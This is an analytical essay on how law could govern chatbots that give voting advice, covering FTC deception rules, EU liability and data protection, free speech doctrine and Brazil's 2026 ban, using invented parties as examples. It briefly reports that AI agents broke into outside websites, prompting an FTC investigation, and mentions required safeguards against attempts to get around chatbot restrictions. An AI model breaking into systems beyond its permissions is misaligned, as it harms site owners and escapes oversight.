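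Disclosure can cure the deception, but Arnold & Porter explain that it must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. Disclosure also matters when drafting state laws, because the FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws that require companies to deceive consumers. A law that made chatbots adjust their recommendations without telling users would be more exposed to that argument than one that made them openly refuse to recommend a party.

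Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF doubt that the FTC can define accuracy. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they argue that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model's behaviour as a whole. They accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, take a narrower view of that power. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not do so "without evaluating the content of the news at issue." A case over the claim "politically neutral" would face the same objection, in addition to the constitutional limits on regulating advice. Szóka and colleagues would confine cases about the content of media to claims that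 are objectively disprovable, and they note that the precedents concerned health. The 95% claim for Vote Finder is disprovable but does not concern health.

They do accept that an AI answer about products can be deceptive if it conceals a financial interest. Extending this to hidden payments from a political party would be reasonable, because the FTC could ask whether the party had paid without judging which party deserved the recommendation.

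The draft has limited legal weight in any case. The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

Unfairness is a separate ground that requires no false claim. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. It usually looks for harm to money, health or safety. A poor match between voter and party would be hard to challenge under this test, since voters can compare parties elsewhere and many benefit from the advice. The FTC would have a better case if a chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong polling date, because a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The provider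 would reply that anyone can check the date on an official website.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but apparently not over political content. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, after the companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The marketing documents could include claims of neutrality, but nothing reported so far suggests that the FTC is looking for such claims.

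### Why damages claims mostly fail

A voter who wants compensation needs a kind of loss that the law recognises. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers only these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, with some exceptions
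- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes

The list does not include a misdirected vote. The Directive's recitals also exclude purely economic loss, so a defeated candidate could not claim lost salary. Under the Directive, courts can order companies to disclose documents and can sometimes presume a defect or a causal link, but these evidence rules do not add a new kind of damage.

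The recitals' distinction between software and information may be a further obstacle. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is an open question whether a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper's advice or a software malfunction.

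National contract and negligence law can sometimes cover wrong advice that costs money. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The passenger could show what he had been told, what he did because of it and how much more he paid. A voter can usually show what the chatbot said, but not what they did because of it or that they lost money.

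Because the ballot is secret, a court has to rely on the voter's own account of how they voted and why. The voter would also have to show that the advice was wrong for them. In the German study, Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample and the formula selected it for 19%, so by that measure at least 10 of every 29 AfD recommendations, about a third, were mismatches. That rate alone is not enough to show that a particular voter's recommendation was probably a mismatch. Any resulting loss is also hard to identify, because a single vote almost never changes the result.

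Contract terms are another barrier, because chatbot providers typically use them to limit the damages they will pay and to tell users to check the answers. European courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers, but removing a limit on damages does not help a voter who has no measurable loss.

### Generated answers and Section 230

In the United States, a provider might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts "Vote for Orchard" on a social network, the network is generally not liable for the post.

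The main reason to think that Section 230 does not protect a chatbot is that it composes its own answers. The immunity does not cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In 2008, a federal appeals court denied Roommates.com immunity for requiring users to state characteristics such as their sex, and for using their answers to match them with housing. A chatbot that asks for a voter's opinions and turns them into a recommendation contributes at least as much to the content.

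Section 230 seems unlikely to protect a provider whose chatbot tells a voter "Orchard is closest to you," because no website contained that statement before the voter asked, but the question remains unsettled. Providers can reply that a model only recombines material written by others, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. That is a fair description of a chatbot that quotes Orchard's manifesto word for word, but it fits the recommendation poorly. Section 230 would not protect a provider's own advertising in any event, and losing the immunity would not give a voter grounds to sue.

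### Political opinions as protected data

Data protection law applies to what voters reveal to the chatbot. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information that reveals a person's political opinions. The statement "I usually vote Harbour" plainly qualifies, and so does a profile from which the provider can infer the same thing. The rules apply if the provider can link the information to an identifiable person, for example through an account.

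A provider needs a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Performing its contract with the user may be enough for answering ordinary questions. For political opinions, Article 9 also requires one of a short list of exceptions, and performing a contract is not among them. The realistic exception is explicit consent, which means clearly agreeing to a specified use. A voter doesn't give that consent just by typing their views. Vote Finder can ask for it before its first question, but a general chatbot can't easily do so because a user may mention a party halfway through a conversation about train tickets. The provider also needs a separate justification for each further purpose, such as storing the opinion for later conversations, training a model on it or using it to select adverts.

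The duty of accuracy covers personal data, so it helps a candidate if a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for them. It doesn't cover a tax promise that a chatbot falsely attributes to Lantern, because a party is not a natural person. A match such as "Orchard is closest to you" is a statement about the voter, and the Court of Justice has held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. A regulator could therefore argue that a bad match is inaccurate data, but this argument is untested and would again require an agreed formula.

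Matching an identifiable voter with a party also counts as profiling under the GDPR, so the provider must disclose it and will often have to assess the risks in advance. Article 22, the stricter rule on automated decisions, probably does not apply. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a system makes about a person, and here the voter decides.

A data protection authority can demand information, order a provider to correct or delete data, prohibit a use of data, and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. After Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. An authority could also prohibit a provider from using political opinions without consent, which would stop most personalised voting advice.

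But the provider could then add a consent screen and resume the same skewed advice. The GDPR does not let the authority require a fair spread of recommendations or forbid voting advice as such. The authority could do nothing about a chatbot that told every anonymous visitor to vote for Orchard without using any personal data. The Dutch authority's intervention in October 2025 was correspondingly mild, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots* records it as a report, not an order.

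Jurisdiction further limits national authorities. When a company has its main EU establishment in another member state, that state's authority normally leads the case. For OpenAI and Google, that is the Irish authority. The Dutch authority can take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, long enough to cover a campaign, but it has to justify the urgency.

### The comparison with financial advice

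Unlike these laws, financial regulation requires advice to suit the person who receives it, and its definition of advice is useful to anyone drafting a law on voting advice. Under MiFID II, the EU's main investment law, investment advice is a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in financial instruments. To count, the recommendation must take account of the client's circumstances or be presented as suitable for that client, so a newspaper column recommending shares to all its readers is not investment advice. The same test would distinguish a chatbot telling a user "Orchard is closest to you" from an editorial endorsing Orchard.

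The duties are harder to transfer than the definition:

| Financial adviser's duty | Equivalent for a voting guide | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the client's aims, finances and experience | Ask about enough issues, and how much each one matters, before naming a party | The guide has to collect more political opinions |
| Recommend only suitable investments | Name only a party that fits the voter's views | Reasonable formulas disagree about fit |
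| Explain why the advice suits the client | Show which of the voter's answers led to the match | A language model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the match |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Disclose payments from parties and ties to them | Indirect influence, such as web pages written for chatbots, is hard to trace |
| Obtain authorisation | Obtain approval before advising voters | The government gains influence over political advice |

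Of a financial adviser's duties, disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest to apply to voting advice, because a regulator can check it without deciding how anyone should vote. The duty to give suitable advice is the hardest to apply. If an adviser puts a pensioner's emergency savings into a speculative fund, a regulator can compare the risk with the client's needs and measure the loss in euros. Voting has no such common measure, and people may reasonably vote against their own financial interests or for a party whose programme they dislike. Claude's tactical advice to the Los Angeles voter served that voter's aim, but a rule that defined suitability as agreement on policy could have treated it as unsuitable.

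## Checking how far free speech protections limit a restriction

None of the laws covered so far prohibits a general chatbot from telling a voter to "vote for Orchard." A legislature that wants to prohibit this will need a new rule, which courts will test against the right to free speech. In the United States, the First Amendment protects this right. In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society."

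The American argument against a restriction has four premises:

1. Advice on how to vote is political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.
2. Voters have their own right to receive the advice, whoever or whatever wrote it.
3. A rule against voting advice restricts speech because of its content.
4. Courts rarely uphold such rules.

### Voting advice as political speech

On election day in 1962, the Birmingham Post-Herald in Alabama urged its readers to vote for a new form of city government. State law made it a crime to solicit votes on election day, and prosecutors charged the editor, James Mills. Alabama argued that the law protected voters from last-minute claims that nobody had time to answer. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court rejected this argument and held the law unconstitutional. The Court noted that the law let people make wild claims the day before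 the election, then stopped newspapers from answering them on election day.

If the protection that lets an editor tell readers how to vote on election day also covers chatbots, a ban on "vote for Orchard" looks very unlikely to survive. But a court could accept that voting advice is political speech when a person gives it and still doubt that a chatbot's answer is speech at all. Mills, the editor, had an opinion and chose to print it, whereas when ChatGPT recommends Orchard, perhaps nobody at OpenAI holds that view or knows that the chatbot expressed it.

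### Whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III had killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company that made it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and it doesn't bind other judges.

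Conway relied on a question that the Supreme Court left open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute about Florida and Texas laws on how social networks moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as expression, but it did not decide whether a feed that responds only to a user's behaviour is also expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would still have made an expressive choice if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts were "hateful."

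TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in *Garcia* that chatbot output isn't protected speech because it lacks human intent and expressive purpose. Barthold (2026) replies in *AI + 1A* that companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. Barthold now works for NetChoice, the industry association that brought the *Moody* case. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC took a middle position at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, saying that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it isn't.

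Iorio's approach fits voting advice best because the human contribution varies so much from one chatbot to another. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to win votes for Lantern has chosen the message, so the chatbot's arguments are the campaign's speech. The newspaper behind Vote Finder has chosen the questions and perhaps the scoring rule, much as an editor would. The provider of a general chatbot has the weakest claim that the chatbot's answers are its own speech, particularly if it says publicly that it doesn't want the chatbot to recommend anyone.

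A provider that trains its chatbot never to name a party has clearly made a choice about what to say, so the chatbot's refusals may have stronger free speech protection than voting advice would. A law requiring every chatbot to recommend parties fairly could therefore be harder to defend than one prohibiting recommendations.

A ruling from August 2026 points the same way, with a federal judge in San Jose refusing to suspend a California law on addictive feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. A state could also describe a chatbot's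 statement that "Orchard is closest to what you told me" as a mirror. The comparison is imperfect because a feed only ranks other people's posts, while a chatbot writes a new sentence with a political message.

Other courts have avoided deciding whether chatbot output is protected speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to a false ChatGPT story about a radio host and ruled for OpenAI without deciding that question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

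### Voters' right to receive the advice

A court may not need to decide whether the speaker has First Amendment rights, because a restriction could violate the voter's own right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The senders included foreign governments, whose First Amendment claims were doubtful, but the Court ruled for the addressees based on the addressees' own rights. In 1976, the Court also struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, largely because the information was valuable to customers.

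In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots, arguing that the model has no rights but the user who reads, weighs and acts on its answer does. Barthold made the same point at the September panel by noting that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. Even Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, and doubted only that those users were receiving speech.

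This argument may protect too much, because every product that produces words has a user who receives them, and companies could invoke users' rights against almost any safety rule. Dobson Santiago would therefore protect the ideas and information that reach the user but not the way a company built the system, while conceding that the two are often hard to separate in a chatbot. Voting advice is one of the easier cases, since a rule that a chatbot must not tell anyone to vote for Orchard limits what the voter may read, while a duty to keep logs or to test a chatbot before an election concerns how the system works.

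Claims based on listeners' rights can also fail. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court acknowledged that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person but let the government refuse him a visa. That decision rested largely on the government's wide powers over immigration, and the government has no comparable power over elections. The argument from listeners' rights is stronger than the argument from the provider's rights, since a voter who asks for advice clearly wants to receive it. But no appeals court has yet applied the listeners' argument to a chatbot.

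### Whether a ban targets speech or a regulated service

If a chatbot's answer is speech, a ban on voting advice is almost certainly content-based. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic. An official would have to read the chatbot's answer to know whether the provider had broken the rule. The ban would allow "Orchard wants a tram line" but not "vote for Orchard".

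A state could reply that it is regulating a service, as it does with financial advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop Christopher Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after revoking his registration as an adviser. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without reaching the First Amendment, because the statute did not cover publications that gave every reader the same advice. Justice Byron White would have decided the constitutional question. In a separate opinion, he wrote that someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs is practicing a profession, unlike a publisher. By that test, as under the EU's definition of investment advice, voting advice matched to an individual resembles a professional service, while a newspaper endorsement does not.

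Later cases undercut most of this argument. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion to display notices, including one about state-funded abortions. The Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It recognised two exceptions, under which states may require certain factual disclosures in commercial speech and regulate professional conduct that involves speech only incidentally, such as obtaining a patient's consent to surgery.

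In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same approach to a counsellor's conversations. Kaley Chiles, whose work consisted entirely of talking, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy intended to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held by 8 votes to 1 that the law discriminated against her views. It sent the case back to the lower courts for the strictest form of review and, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail. Colorado could not avoid this review by calling the conversations treatment. "The First Amendment is no word game," the Court wrote in its opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw.Similarly, a state would not avoid the strictest review by labelling voting advice a "service."

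Colorado allowed counsellors to express one view and not the other. A ban on all recommendations would treat Harbour, Orchard and Lantern alike, which helps the state. The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, from a conservative outlet that welcomed the ruling, reads Justice Elena Kagan's concurring opinion as leaving room for laws that restrict a topic without taking sides. But neutrality may not be enough, because the Alabama law struck down in *Mills* took no side either.

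A critical essay on SCOTUSblog asks whether states can still regulate any professional advice after *Chiles*, and notes that the majority pointed to malpractice suits as the remedy for harmful advice. Such suits, like other damages claims, are of little use to a voter.

### How strict scrutiny works

Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based limits on political speech. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that its law is the least restrictive way to serve that interest. Laws occasionally pass this test. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, relying on a long history of intimidation at the polls.

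*Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) shows how a court goes through these steps. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, a California election deepfake law that let almost anyone who received a deceptive video about a candidate or an election sue over it. The judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that deepfakes can mislead voters. But the law failed because California had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate, such as relying on defamation law, paying for public education or encouraging fact-checking. The fact-checking tools suggested by the plaintiffs' expert included Grok, a chatbot that gives voting advice.

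The judge also found the law too vague. It covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, but the same video may put off one voter and please another. A ban on answers "likely to influence a vote" would have the same defect.

A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes. The same judge struck it down in August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. He ruled that federal law preempted it, as his words quoted in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos* (Adams, 2025) show, so the ruling is not a precedent on free speech.

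In September 2026, a court ruled against Montana's law for the same reason as in the AB 2839 case. A political committee had altered photographs of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that the court found a compelling interest but concluded that the law was not narrowly tailored. The court suspended enforcement only against the committee and its treasurer, so the law still applies to everyone else.

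Free speech law substantially protects even deliberate lies about politics. Minnesota had made it a crime to publish campaign material about a ballot question knowing it was false, or with reckless disregard for whether it was. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down the law. The court considered counter-speech a less restrictive remedy and noted that opponents could use complaints as a campaign tactic. If a state can't punish deliberate lies about a ballot measure, it will also struggle to punish unintentional errors in matching a voter's views to a choice on the ballot.

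States may have more room to restrict false statements about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "political" badges and clothing inside polling places because the word gave election staff no workable standard. But the Court said it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. In *Kohls*, the judge likewise suggested that California could limit its law to demonstrable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting.

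### Compelled disclosures

The First Amendment protects the choice of what not to say, so it limits laws that require a provider to add information as well as laws that forbid advice. The most lenient test for such requirements comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. It held that a state may compel a disclosure in commercial speech if the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably relates to preventing deception, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

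A notice on Vote Finder's subscription page that "an AI system produces these matches" would probably pass. A notice that "This chatbot favours the AfD" would be controversial, even if a test supported it. A warning inside each answer faces another problem, because an answer about parties isn't an advertisement. The *Kohls* court applied strict scrutiny to mandatory labels on satire and found that the required text would often fill the screen.

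Rules requiring disclosure of who paid for a message are easier to defend. In *Citizens United*, which also freed corporate political spending, eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring political adverts to name their sponsor. They applied "exacting" scrutiny, under which a rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. The *Kohls* judge thought even transparency rules in campaign finance trigger strict scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with that part of *Citizens United*.

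Courts may be more willing to uphold technical disclosure rules than political labelling rules. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what their training data contains. The developer xAI has appealed.

### Proportionality in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction on expression has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim (such as protecting the rights of others), and is proportionate to that aim. The Court strongly protects political speech, but it also leaves governments some discretion, which it calls the margin of appreciation.

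Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly includes the freedom to "receive" information and ideas, so whether a machine can speak matters less here. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the rights of three law academics by blocking YouTube, which they used in their work. The Court has not yet decided a case on chatbot output.

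*Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998) is the closest precedent on voting advice. Before the 1992 general election, the anti-abortion campaigner Phyllis Bowman had about 25,000 leaflets distributed in Halifax, describing the main candidates' positions on abortion and embryo research. British law barred people outside the candidates' campaigns from spending more than £5 on publications meant to promote a candidate. The Court held by 14 votes to 6 that the limit was disproportionate, because in practice it stopped Bowman from getting this information to local voters. But it also accepted that free speech and free elections can conflict, and that a state may need restrictions around an election that would be unacceptable at other times.

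In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Court voted 9 to 8 to uphold a total ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. An animal rights group had tried to broadcast an advert about the treatment of primates. The majority gave weight to Parliament's careful study of the question, the special power of broadcasting, and the other media still open to the group, including the internet. They also held that whether a less restrictive rule was possible was not the central question, which is nearly the reverse of the American approach.

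European states also have a duty with no close American counterpart. Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 requires them to hold elections under conditions that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people" in choosing the legislature, so it does not normally cover presidential or municipal elections. In *Bradshaw and Others v. United Kingdom* (2025), a case about alleged Russian interference, the Court accepted that states must not stay passive when there is evidence of a threat to their elections, but left the choice of measures largely to them and found no violation. The duty can help justify a restriction on voting advice, but it could hardly require one on present evidence, since nobody has shown that the advice distorts results.

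### How four kinds of rule would probably fare

| Rule | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban on voting advice from chatbots | Probably fails | Could survive if short and limited to recommendations |
| Ban on false information about voting procedures | Probably survives for deliberate falsehoods, doubtful for honest errors | Probably survives if penalties are moderate |
| Disclosure duty | Probably survives for sponsors' names, doubtful for warnings in every answer | Probably survives |
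| Ban on paid placement | Probably fails, except for foreign payers | Probably survives with good evidence |

An American court would probably find a total ban both too broad and too narrow. It would prohibit good recommendations along with bad ones, yet leave newspapers and influencers free to recommend anyone. The state also has less restrictive options, such as publishing chatbots' test results or paying for a reliable voting guide. The best experiments would be hard for the state to rely on because they concern chatbots that argue for a candidate, and the First Amendment doesn't let a state suppress arguments because they persuade people. A ban would be more likely to survive if it covered only general chatbots and not campaigns' and newspapers' tools, because a court might decide that nobody is speaking through a general chatbot.

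In Europe, a ban on chatbot voting advice in the last weeks of a campaign would still leave voters with StemWijzer, the press and the parties' own material, whereas Bowman had no comparable way to reach voters in Halifax. The government would still need evidence that chatbots give bad advice, and the Dutch tests provide some. A ban that also covered comparisons of party positions would probably fail, because it would prohibit much the same information as Bowman's leaflets contained.

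A ban on false information about voting procedures is the prohibition most likely to survive a free speech challenge, because officials can check a polling date without judging anyone's politics. But the statement in *Mansky* covers only messages intended to mislead, and chatbot errors are rarely intentional. Requiring companies to correct errors that an election office has reported would be safer than fining them for every wrong answer. In Europe, the size of the penalty also matters. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Ukraine had violated a man's freedom of expression by giving him a suspended prison sentence for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper that reported a candidate's death.

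In the United States, whether a disclosure requirement survives depends mostly on what the notice says and where it appears. *Citizens United* supports requiring a short statement that names whoever paid for a recommendation, but requiring a paragraph of warnings before every political answer would invite the objection that succeeded in *Kohls*. A European court would be more receptive to both requirements, provided that the notice was accurate and did not make the answer hard to find.

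A ban on paid placement would stop Orchard from buying a recommendation. American courts treat paying to spread a political message as part of free speech, but the state could require a label instead. It could also bar foreign nationals from paying for recommendations, since the Supreme Court in 2012 affirmed a ruling that upheld the federal ban on their election spending. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the United Kingdom's ban on political broadcasting adverts by a single vote, partly because the majority thought television more powerful than the internet. A government defending a similar ban for chatbots would need to show that a paid recommendation in a private conversation can influence a voter at least as much as a television advert.

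## Brazil's ban on chatbot voting advice and how it worked in the 2026 election

Seven months before Brazil's general election of October 2026, the Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) banned all voting advice from chatbots. The TSE runs the country's elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes about them. In tests over the following months, chatbots often declined to choose a candidate but then ranked the candidates, which the ban also appears to forbid. The TSE does not seem to have punished any provider for this.

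### What the rule forbids

The ban is part of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the court's seven judges approved unanimously on 2 March. The resolution amended the TSE's 2019 rules on election campaigning by adding paragraph 1-C to Article 28. The new paragraph addresses "application providers" that offer AI systems or equivalent technology. They may not:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties
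- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, whether directly or indirectly

Two further items forbid sexual images of candidates and election adverts that depict political violence against women.

The whole ban applies even if the user asks for advice. Without that provision, a provider could have argued that it only supplied what the user wanted, since voting advice nearly always begins with a question from the voter. The ban also has no start or end date, while the same resolution's rule on new AI-made images and voices of candidates applies only from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

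Under Brazil's ban, a chatbot asked about the invented city election could not tell a voter "vote for Orchard" or "Orchard is closest to you," and it could not rank the parties' transport plans. It could still explain that Harbour wants a tram line. A list of the three parties is a harder case, because one party has to come first and the word "prioritise" in the ban could cover that. An accurate comparison that makes Lantern look careless with money might also count as indirect disfavour.

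"Application provider" is the Brazilian legal term for a company that runs an online service. It clearly includes OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and it would include a newspaper that offered its readers Vote Finder. The term is a poorer fit for a company that only rents its model to the newspaper. The words "equivalent technology" might even extend the ban to a voting advice application that uses a fixed formula, although nothing in the court's reasoning suggests the judges had such questionnaires in mind.

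### The TSE's power to make the rule

The TSE issued the ban without a vote in Congress, relying on the Electoral Code and two articles of the Elections Law of 1997. Article 57-J requires the court to adapt the law's provisions on internet campaigning to the technology that exists at each election. Article 105 allows it to issue the instructions needed to carry out the law if it does so by 5 March of the election year and holds a public hearing first. The judges met that deadline three days early.

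The hearing took place on 4 February. The draft on campaigning drew 326 contributions, the second-highest number for any of the 2026 resolutions. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge in charge of the text, told the court that the final version incorporated some of them. His written vote doesn't describe participants' arguments about chatbots. He gives one reason for the ban, to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote, and elsewhere praises campaigning in the "real world" because algorithms can't manipulate it.

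This is a thin justification for a total ban. The vote cites no test of chatbots' advice and doesn't discuss a milder rule, such as a warning or a duty to correct errors. When the European Court of Human Rights upheld the British ban on political broadcasting adverts, it gave weight to Parliament's careful study of the question. A European government that copied the Brazilian text would need to do a similar study.

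Article 105 also bars the TSE's instructions from restricting rights or creating penalties that the Elections Law doesn't contain. Nunes Marques quotes the article in his vote but leaves out that clause. A provider could use the clause to argue that only Congress can forbid a chatbot from giving political opinions.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has precedents that could be used for or against the ban. In 2018 it struck down part of the Elections Law that barred broadcasters from spreading opinions for or against a candidate. Paragraph 1-C places a similar restriction on chatbots, but the 2018 case was about journalists and comedians, and judges may doubt that a chatbot has opinions to protect. In October 2022 the court refused to suspend a TSE resolution that gave the electoral court strong powers to remove false election content. No provider appears to have challenged the 2026 ban, so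 it is unclear which precedent the court would follow.

### A ban without its own penalty

Paragraph 1-C sets no fine, probably because of the limit in Article 105. The Elections Law sets fines of 5,000 to 30,000 reais for breaking its rules on internet campaigning, but they apply to the user responsible for the content and to any candidate who knowingly benefits from it. That wording would point to the voter who asked the question if it were applied to a chatbot's answer, and the TSE can't have meant to fine the voter.

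Other parts of the resolution help less than they first seem to. Article 15 now mentions daily fines to enforce court orders, but its wording covers only breaches of that article. Article 9-I lets a judge make the accused party prove that AI content was lawful, but only in cases under Articles 9-B to 9-E, so someone complaining about voting advice still has to prove the case. Article 9-E makes providers jointly liable if they fail to take down certain AI-made content immediately during the election period. It refers to content that people publish or share, and a chatbot's private answer is neither published nor shared, though a prosecutor might argue that a recommendation counts.

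The most practical remedy is a court order. A party, candidate or prosecutor could ask an electoral judge to order a provider to stop the practice, and the judge could set a daily fine for noncompliance under the general rules of civil procedure. The fine would not penalise answers given before the order. The order would have to cover the chatbot's behaviour in general, rather than a single answer.

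### Compliance plans under Ordinance 463

The TSE took nearly five months to tell providers how to demonstrate compliance. On 30 July, with Nunes Marques now its president, the TSE (2026) published Ordinance 463, which gave large online services until 16 August to file compliance plans. The services had 17 days to file, and the court then had seven weeks to study the plans before the first round on 4 October.

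Services with more than five million monthly active users in Brazil must file a plan. Services owned by the same group count together, so Google could not leave out Gemini by arguing that most of its Brazilian users come for the search engine. The TSE can also demand a simplified plan from a smaller service that has a large influence on political debate. Non-profit online encyclopaedias and services that mainly offer editorially controlled content don't have to file, but they must still obey the ban. Vote Finder could therefore break the ban without having to file a plan.

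For chatbots, the main requirements are in Article 15 of the ordinance. A plan must describe:

- the technical safeguards that stop the system from giving opinions, favouring candidates or parties, or recommending a vote
- the means of detecting and blocking attempts to get around those safeguards
- any stress tests of the safeguards, and how often the provider runs them before and during the election period

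The first item omits the ban's words "rank" and "prioritise". Ranking was still forbidden, because the article refers to the whole of paragraph 1-C. But a provider could answer the item by describing how its chatbot avoids recommendations, while saying little about the order in which it names candidates.

The ordinance is stricter about proof. Under Article 4, a provider cannot demonstrate compliance through its own declaration alone, and general commitments and statements of intent do not count. Each measure needs a deadline, an expected result and a schedule for reaching it, and the expected result may not simply restate the legal duty. "Our chatbot will not recommend candidates" would therefore be inadequate, but a provider could plan to ask the chatbot 1,000 election questions a week and get a recommendation in fewer than ten answers. Such figures are meant for following a provider's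 progress and are not binding targets.

The TSE can ask for clarification, order changes to a plan and order a technical audit. Providers get at least ten working days to answer a question or amend a plan. They may withhold information by citing trade secrets, a foreign legal prohibition or technical impossibility. The court's president decides whether the reason is good enough, and if it isn't, the TSE publicly records partial non-compliance on that point.

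Plans have a public part and a restricted part that only designated court staff may read. Providers may not put a whole measure in the restricted part, and they must publish an overall indicator of its results. But the detailed stress test results stay restricted, and providers don't have to include them in their post-election reports. A voter can therefore learn that OpenAI tests ChatGPT's refusals, but perhaps not how often ChatGPT fails those tests.

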